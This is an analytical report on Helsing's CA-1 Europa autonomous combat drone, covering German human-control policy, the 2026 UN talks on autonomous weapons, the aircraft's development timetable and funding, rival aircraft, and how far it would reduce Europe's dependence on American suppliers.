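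Germany and France have agreed on conditions that they believe ensure human control. People must understand how the weapon works, set its rules of engagement, and define its mission, including target types, duration and area. They must also take responsibility for its use, including any violations of the law. The operator in the launcher example could meet these conditions before the link failed. None of them requires a person to see the target just before the weapon hits it, so human control would depend largely on the limits on area and time.

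In the same policy, the ministry describes AI as a tool that supports decisions but does not make them autonomously, and it wants humans to keep control of critical decisions. It remains open which decisions are critical. A ministry spokeswoman declined to give a general answer when Eckert (2026, *Autonome Waffen*) asked which steps of an attack a human must decide. She said the decision to use military force remains with humans, but the role of partly autonomous functions depends on the case.

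The ministry gave Eckert two examples. In one, a human activates a ship's defences, which then fight off incoming missiles, drones or boats by themselves. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, without further human interaction. The second is closer to a CA-1 strike because the weapon attacks people or equipment on the ground. In 2020, the government had told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. Eckert reads the new wording as a broader idea of human control, and the suppressive fire example supports that reading.

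Germany must also carry out a legal review before it introduces the aircraft. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers would need to know which targets the software may select and how often it makes mistakes, so Helsing would have to give them a lot of information that it does not make public.

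Separately, the ministry checks that an AI system complies with the law, ethical norms and NATO's principles for responsible use, and it requires a new check after any substantial change. Helsing advertises that it can retrain Centaur in hours, but if retraining counts as a substantial change, these checks may determine how quickly updates can be deployed. The European Union's AI Act would add little, since it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

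### The UN talks in Geneva

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and the latest attempt to start negotiations failed in November 2026. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group finished three years of work on 4 September by adopting a joint report. The review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, then had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations based on this work.

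On 22 October, Germany was among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain, whose air force Helsing also hopes to supply, did not join them. Germany supports a treaty, but not necessarily a strict one. Eckert reports that it argued in Geneva that permanent, direct human control is unnecessary.

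ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the states left the future instrument's legal status unsettled. Helsing wants the strike version of the CA-1 in service in 2029. Even if diplomats meet their deadline, states would still have to ratify a binding protocol, so the aircraft could easily enter service first. Until a protocol takes effect, the existing law of armed conflict would bind a German buyer, as would national policy, which a later government can change.

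### Criticism and replies

Little of the public criticism concerns the CA-1 itself. The OECD's *Helsing Unveils AI-Controlled Autonomous Combat Drone CA-1 Europa* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the unveiling as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, but the summary is AI-generated and the OECD says that entries do not represent its official views. *Skybound Autonomy* (2025), an analysis of the aircraft, calls for transparency about the threshold for lethal action, proportionality, and accountability for harm to civilians. These demands are sensible, but Helsing's brief descriptions of the command system do not meet them.

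Campaigners mostly address autonomous weapons in general. After the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using AI to find targets. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it fell short of the binding deal the secretary-general had wanted. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing law. The German ministry's AI policy warns that opponents may hand more decisions to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier for German forces. That risk is a reason for quick defences, but it does not show that a strike on a truck must go ahead without human confirmation.

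Experts close to the German military also disagree about how useful the word "autonomous" is. In the Ethik und Militär interview about the FCAS fighter programme and its drones, Professor Wolfgang Koch preferred "automation" and asked whether a coffee machine is autonomous because it makes coffee unaided. Frank Sauer, a political scientist who studies military AI, wrote for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, that Germany should use the opportunities of autonomous weapons but leave decisions over life and death to humans as far as possible. Koch is right that the label can mislead, but calling onboard target selection "automation" would not change who or what chooses the target.

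The best-known protest against Helsing came from musicians. Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek chairs Helsing, and his investment firm led its €600 million funding round in June 2025. Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack then announced that they were leaving Spotify because they objected to the link between their music and military AI. All three made their announcements before Helsing unveiled the CA-1, so their protest was about the company and its investor. Spotify replied that it and Helsing are separate companies. Helsing said that its technology goes to European countries for deterrence and for defence against Russia's aggression in Ukraine. In that statement, it did not address how much autonomy its weapons may have.

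## Can it be ready on time, and would it make Europe less dependent?

Helsing's timetable has barely changed since the unveiling. The company expects the CA-1 to fly in 2027 and enter service around the end of the decade. Press reports give service dates up to two years apart, mostly because they count the same four-year period from different starting dates.

### What Helsing has promised, and when

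In its release of 25 September 2025, Helsing expected the production version to be operational "within the next four years", or by September 2029. Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* therefore put 2029 in its headline. Reuters' *Germany's Helsing unveils 'Europa' combat drone* (2025) instead reported a first flight in 2027 and military availability "within the following four years", which allows until 2031, and AVweb's *New 36-Foot Combat Drone Revealed* also reported service before 2031. Helsing's own wording supports the earlier date. Torsten Reil, one of its two chief executives, repeated the 2029 date in February 2026, according to Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026).

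In July 2026, *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* reported that Helsing planned test flights in 2027 and first deliveries to the German armed forces before 2030. Delivery is an easier target than operational service, because an air force still has to train operators and test weapons after it receives a new aircraft. If the first CA-1 arrived in December 2029, Helsing would meet the July target but miss the original one. Helsing may have relaxed its schedule slightly, or the wording may just be imprecise.

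When the CA-1 was unveiled, Shephard's *Helsing targets European market with new CA-1 combat drone* reported that Helsing expected to begin ground tests of a prototype "in the coming months". Helsing does not appear to have announced any test results or a delay. In June 2026, Helsing said it was already building the strike version, and at the end of September n-tv still gave 2027 as the date of the first flight.

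A first flight in mid-2027 would leave about two years until September 2029. Boeing's Ghost Bat has taken much longer. It first flew in February 2021 and fired an air-to-air missile in December 2025. Boeing announced the aircraft's first release of an air-to-ground weapon only on 1 December 2026, according to hartpunkt's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat setzt erstmals erfolgreich Luft-Boden-Waffe ein* (2026). Australia expects a first operational capability in 2028, seven years after the first flight. The American Valkyrie first flew in 2019, and the US Marine Corps did not select it until January 2026.

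Those programmes began with less urgency, and Helsing can learn from them, so the work could take less than seven years. But Helsing would have to do the same work in less than a third of the time, on its first jet. It seems possible that Germany could have a few early aircraft by the end of 2029, but a squadron that could fly deep strikes seems unlikely.

### Paying for an aircraft that nobody has ordered

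Helsing is putting hundreds of millions of euros of its own money into the CA-1, and in July 2026 it raised another $1.8 billion from investors. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* says the new money is for developing the aircraft, but Helsing also has strike drones, underwater gliders and a satellite project to pay for, so the CA-1 will probably get only part of it. The article gives the sum in euros, though the headline of the same outlet's earlier story gives it in dollars.

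Governments usually order a combat aircraft before a company develops it. They set the requirements, pay for most of the development and bear much of the loss if it fails. Helsing has started without an order, which saves it years of waiting for requirements and budgets and spares taxpayers the bill if the design fails. But Helsing has to guess what the air force will want. If Germany asks for more range than a 4-tonne aircraft can achieve, Helsing must redesign the CA-1 at its own expense or lose the sale.

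The number of aircraft sold also affects the price. A development cost of €500 million, for example, would add €2.5 million to the price of each aircraft if 200 were sold, but €10 million if only 50 were, which is a lot for an aircraft that an air force should be able to afford to lose. If Helsing has a one-in-three chance of winning the German order, a win must bring in three times the development cost, before other expenses, for the company to break even on average. Exports would improve its odds of recovering the investment.

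The supplier orders known so far are small. Hensoldt announced in July 2026 that Helsing would take the first three CAIRAS missile warning systems, the first firm order for self-protection equipment under their February 2026 partnership. Three systems would suit a handful of test aircraft. The two companies are also working with Kongsberg, a Norwegian defence company, on reconnaissance satellites that are due by 2029 and supposed to supply data for the CA-1. A delay to the satellites could therefore limit what the CA-1 can do even if the aircraft is ready on time.

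Helsing does have German government work in a related field. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to develop CFSN, software to connect crewed and uncrewed combat aircraft. The plan included two experimental uncrewed aircraft. By 4 November, Helsing had delivered a first release of the project's mission software, according to *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (Großwald, 2026). The project gives Helsing income and a close relationship with the buyer, but it is not an order for the CA-1.

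### Doubts about Helsing as an aircraft maker

Helsing has never built a large combat aircraft, and the best evidence of its ability as a manufacturer comes from much smaller drones. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that two types of German one-way attack drone, from Helsing and its rival Stark, passed live-fire trials in November 2026, with first deliveries due before the end of the year. The CA-1 would be more than 300 times as heavy as Helsing's HX-2 drone, which weighs about 12 kg. Grob has built aircraft of similar weight to the CA-1, but only trainers.

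Anduril, an American defence company, offers a more encouraging comparison. It was also known mainly for software and smaller systems when it bought Blue Force Technologies, the designer of the Fury combat drone, in 2023. The US Air Force picked the Fury for its first group of collaborative combat aircraft in 2024, and it first flew in October 2025, about two years after the purchase. Helsing completed its purchase of Grob in July 2025, so a first flight in 2027 would take about as long. However, Blue Force had already spent years designing the Fury, and Anduril had a government customer before the first flight. Anduril's example makes Helsing's date for a first flight believable, but it is little evidence that the aircraft will enter service on time.

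Certification could also take longer than construction. The maker of an uncrewed aircraft has to convince the authorities that it will not fall on a town or hit an airliner, and a neural network makes this harder because engineers cannot check its behaviour line by line. A common remedy is to let conventional software override the network whenever it approaches a set limit. Early flights can also take place in closed airspace. Germany has had trouble with certification before, with the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone with an American airframe and German sensors. The defence ministry abandoned it in 2013, after spending more than €500 million, because approval to fly in European airspace could have cost about as much again.

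Europe's record with joint combat aircraft is another reason for doubt. The project to build a Franco-German-Spanish fighter, the centre of FCAS, collapsed in 2026. *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (Sprenger, 2026) quotes Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, as saying "we wouldn’t set up a program in this way again". Private money is an advantage here because Helsing can choose an engine or change a wing without negotiating each country's share of the work. But it still needs a government to buy the aircraft, and Germany has just lengthened its own timetable.

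### Germany's competition and the rival aircraft

Germany originally wanted its first collaborative combat aircraft by 2029. One option, at an initial cost of more than €800 million, was to buy about 12 Ghost Bats as a stopgap while a competition ran, according to *轉向歐洲自主！德國改「競爭優先」路線 要MQ-28幽靈蝙蝠「入列排隊」* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by Politico and Breaking Defense. That is about €67 million per aircraft, although the sum presumably includes adaptation, equipment and support.

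The ministry rejected the Ghost Bat as a stopgap in October 2026. Its internal assessment had found that the aircraft needed major changes for ground attack and would miss the 2029 date anyway. It had also judged the German-led options, including the CA-1, insufficiently mature. Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, confirmed on 19 October that Germany would hold an open competition instead (Militarnyi, *Germany Abandoned Plans to Directly Purchase MQ-28 Ghost Bat Uncrewed Fighter Jets*, 2026). Trials could begin in 2027, and the chosen aircraft could enter service in the early 2030s.

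The decision helps Helsing because it denies a rival a faster route and gives the CA-1 time to fly. But if the trials start early in 2027, Helsing may have no aircraft to enter, and its investors may have to wait longer for revenue. A German order by 2029 now looks less likely, whatever Helsing achieves.

These are the four aircraft most closely linked to the German requirement:

| Aircraft | Airframe | Mission system | Flown? | Date promised |
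|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1 Europa | Helsing and Grob, Germany | Helsing and Hensoldt, Germany | No, first flight due in 2027 | Operational in 2029 |
| Airbus U740 Valkyrie | Kratos, United States | Airbus, Europe | Yes, in the US since 2019 and in Europe since 2026 | Combat-ready by 2029 |
| Airbus U760 Ravenstorm | Airbus, Europe | Airbus, Europe | No flight announced | Ready from 2032 |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat, from Boeing and Rheinmetall | Boeing, Australia | Boeing, with German software and sensors to be added | Yes, more than 150 flights by earlier versions | 2029, offered before Germany chose a competition |

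There may be more competitors. InternetUA's *Німеччина відмовилася від прямої закупівлі MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2026) names the American drone maker General Atomics as a possible bidder with its Gambit family, and Warsight's *Flight of the Valkyrie* (2026) lists two Anduril designs.

The Ghost Bat has the longest test record of the four. However, Blocks 1 and 2 made the test flights, and Germany is being offered Block 3, according to *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026). This version adds an internal weapons bay, a larger wing and more range, so some testing will have to start again. Rheinmetall would integrate the aircraft into German systems. Diehl Defence and the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz have also joined the team, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Boeing expands German MQ-28 Ghost Bat industry team*. Boeing's release of an air-to-ground weapon in December partly answers the ministry's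 doubts about ground attack, but it came after the decision.

Airbus and Kratos announced the Valkyrie's first European flight on 12 October 2026. The aircraft took off without a runway, using a rocket-assisted launch from a rail. *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (Großwald, 2026) reports that it reached 80 per cent of the speed of sound and received new tasks in flight. Airbus is fitting its own mission system, MARS, which pilots the aircraft autonomously. Warsight reports that the next flight is not due until 2027, with tests alongside Eurofighters to follow. *Airbus U740 Valkyrie completes first European flight* (Kolibowski, 2026) gives 2029 as Airbus's target for a combat-ready system. Airbus is ahead of Helsing, but its test programme is not fast, with only one European flight in 2026.

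### How European would the CA-1 be?

Reil argues that Europe should not depend on third parties for aircraft like this. A foreign government can hold back spare parts or software updates, or forbid a sale to an ally. Warsight also mentions European fears that foreign firms could build in a "back door" or a "kill switch". The Helsing–Hensoldt release of February 2026, as printed in Force India's *HENSOLDT and Helsing Join Forces for CA-1 Europa Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, goes further and promises "purely national technology and supply chains". It also refers to a "German and European technology architecture", which is a looser and more realistic standard.

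The airframe and sensors best support the claim that the CA-1 would make Europe less dependent, since they come from Grob and Hensoldt, which are both German. Shephard reported that other European manufacturers would help build the aircraft, but Helsing had not named them.

The largest gap is the engine, which Helsing still has not named. Many small jets of about this weight use engines from Williams International, an American company that also powers Anduril's Fury. If Helsing has chosen an American engine, the US government could stop deliveries of engines and parts. Existing aircraft would keep flying for a while, but replacing the engine would mean redesigning the air inlets and rear fuselage and repeating many flight tests. Helsing's silence is disappointing because a European engine would be strong evidence for its promise.

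None of the bidders can realistically become fully independent in computer chips, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Helsing has not said which processors the CA-1 will carry. But chips it has already bought work without the maker's permission, so Helsing could store enough for several years of production, which is easier than storing engines.

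The CA-1 could carry European weapons, but its payload limits the choice. Germany's Taurus cruise missile weighs about 1,400 kg, nearly three times the strike version's reported payload of 500 kg. There are smaller European missiles, such as Diehl's IRIS-T for air combat. Helsing might also use the American weapons linked to the Ghost Bat and the Valkyrie, including the GBU-39 glide bomb, because they are light and widely available. Until Helsing publishes a list of weapons, outsiders can't tell how much a deep strike by the CA-1 would depend on non-European ones.

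Helsing's strongest case for reducing Europe's dependence is its software, since Centaur comes from a European company. Germany would still depend on Helsing, and a domestic supplier can also raise prices or go bankrupt. The CFSN project addresses this problem because Germany owns the project's mission software, MissionOSBw, and Helsing has given the source code to the procurement office. It is unclear whether the CA-1 will use that software. Having Centaur's code would not be enough to make Germany independent of Helsing, because the air force would also need the company's simulators and training system to adapt the agent to a new missile or sensor.

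Even one American component can restrict exports. If a part falls under American arms export rules, the aircraft's owner generally needs American approval to pass the aircraft to another country. In 2018, an American component in the Franco-British SCALP cruise missile held up a French sale to Egypt. Removing every such part from the CA-1 would end the need for American approval, but Germany could still block exports. It refused for years to approve a sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia that Britain wanted, and gave way only in January 2024. Even with an entirely German supply chain, a British or Polish air force would still depend on another country.

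Two US venture capital firms, General Catalyst and Accel, invested in Helsing in earlier funding rounds. This creates less dependence than relying on a foreign engine or export-controlled component, because minority shareholders cannot ground a fleet and Germany can block a foreign takeover of a defence company. The investors could still press Helsing to put a larger market ahead of German needs.

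Other European countries are developing their own aircraft. Warsight lists Britain's Brontanax, a Saab concept from Sweden and a French project with a flight test planned for 2028. It warns that national designs without common standards could be expensive and work badly together. If each large country buys its own, Europe would depend less on America but pay more per aircraft, and Helsing may be left with Germany and a few smaller customers.

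### Airbus's faster route

Airbus argues that the Valkyrie, which combines a proven American airframe with a European mission system, will arrive sooner. The mission system determines how the aircraft behaves, so European control of it removes much of the worry about a hidden switch. Sven Heursch, the chief digital officer of Helsing's partner HENSOLDT, says that digital sovereignty "is decided in the architecture, the code and the infrastructure", which supports Airbus's approach because he does not list the airframe.

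But the mission system still sends its commands through the aircraft's flight controls, which Kratos knows best. Airbus would need enough technical data to certify, repair and modify the aircraft without American help. With the Euro Hawk, German officials had trouble getting the documents they needed from the American side. Airbus could reduce this risk by making the Valkyrie in Europe under a licence that includes the full design data, though American export rules would probably still apply.

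Airbus's argument was strongest while Germany insisted on 2029. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the new competition to run into the next decade, and each year of delay makes early delivery less of an advantage. Airbus also plans to have its own design, the Ravenstorm, ready by 2032, which would answer many of the same concerns about an American airframe. The CA-1's best opportunity is therefore the period between the arrival of the two Airbus aircraft, and Helsing can use it only if the CA-1 first flies on time and its engine turns out to be European.
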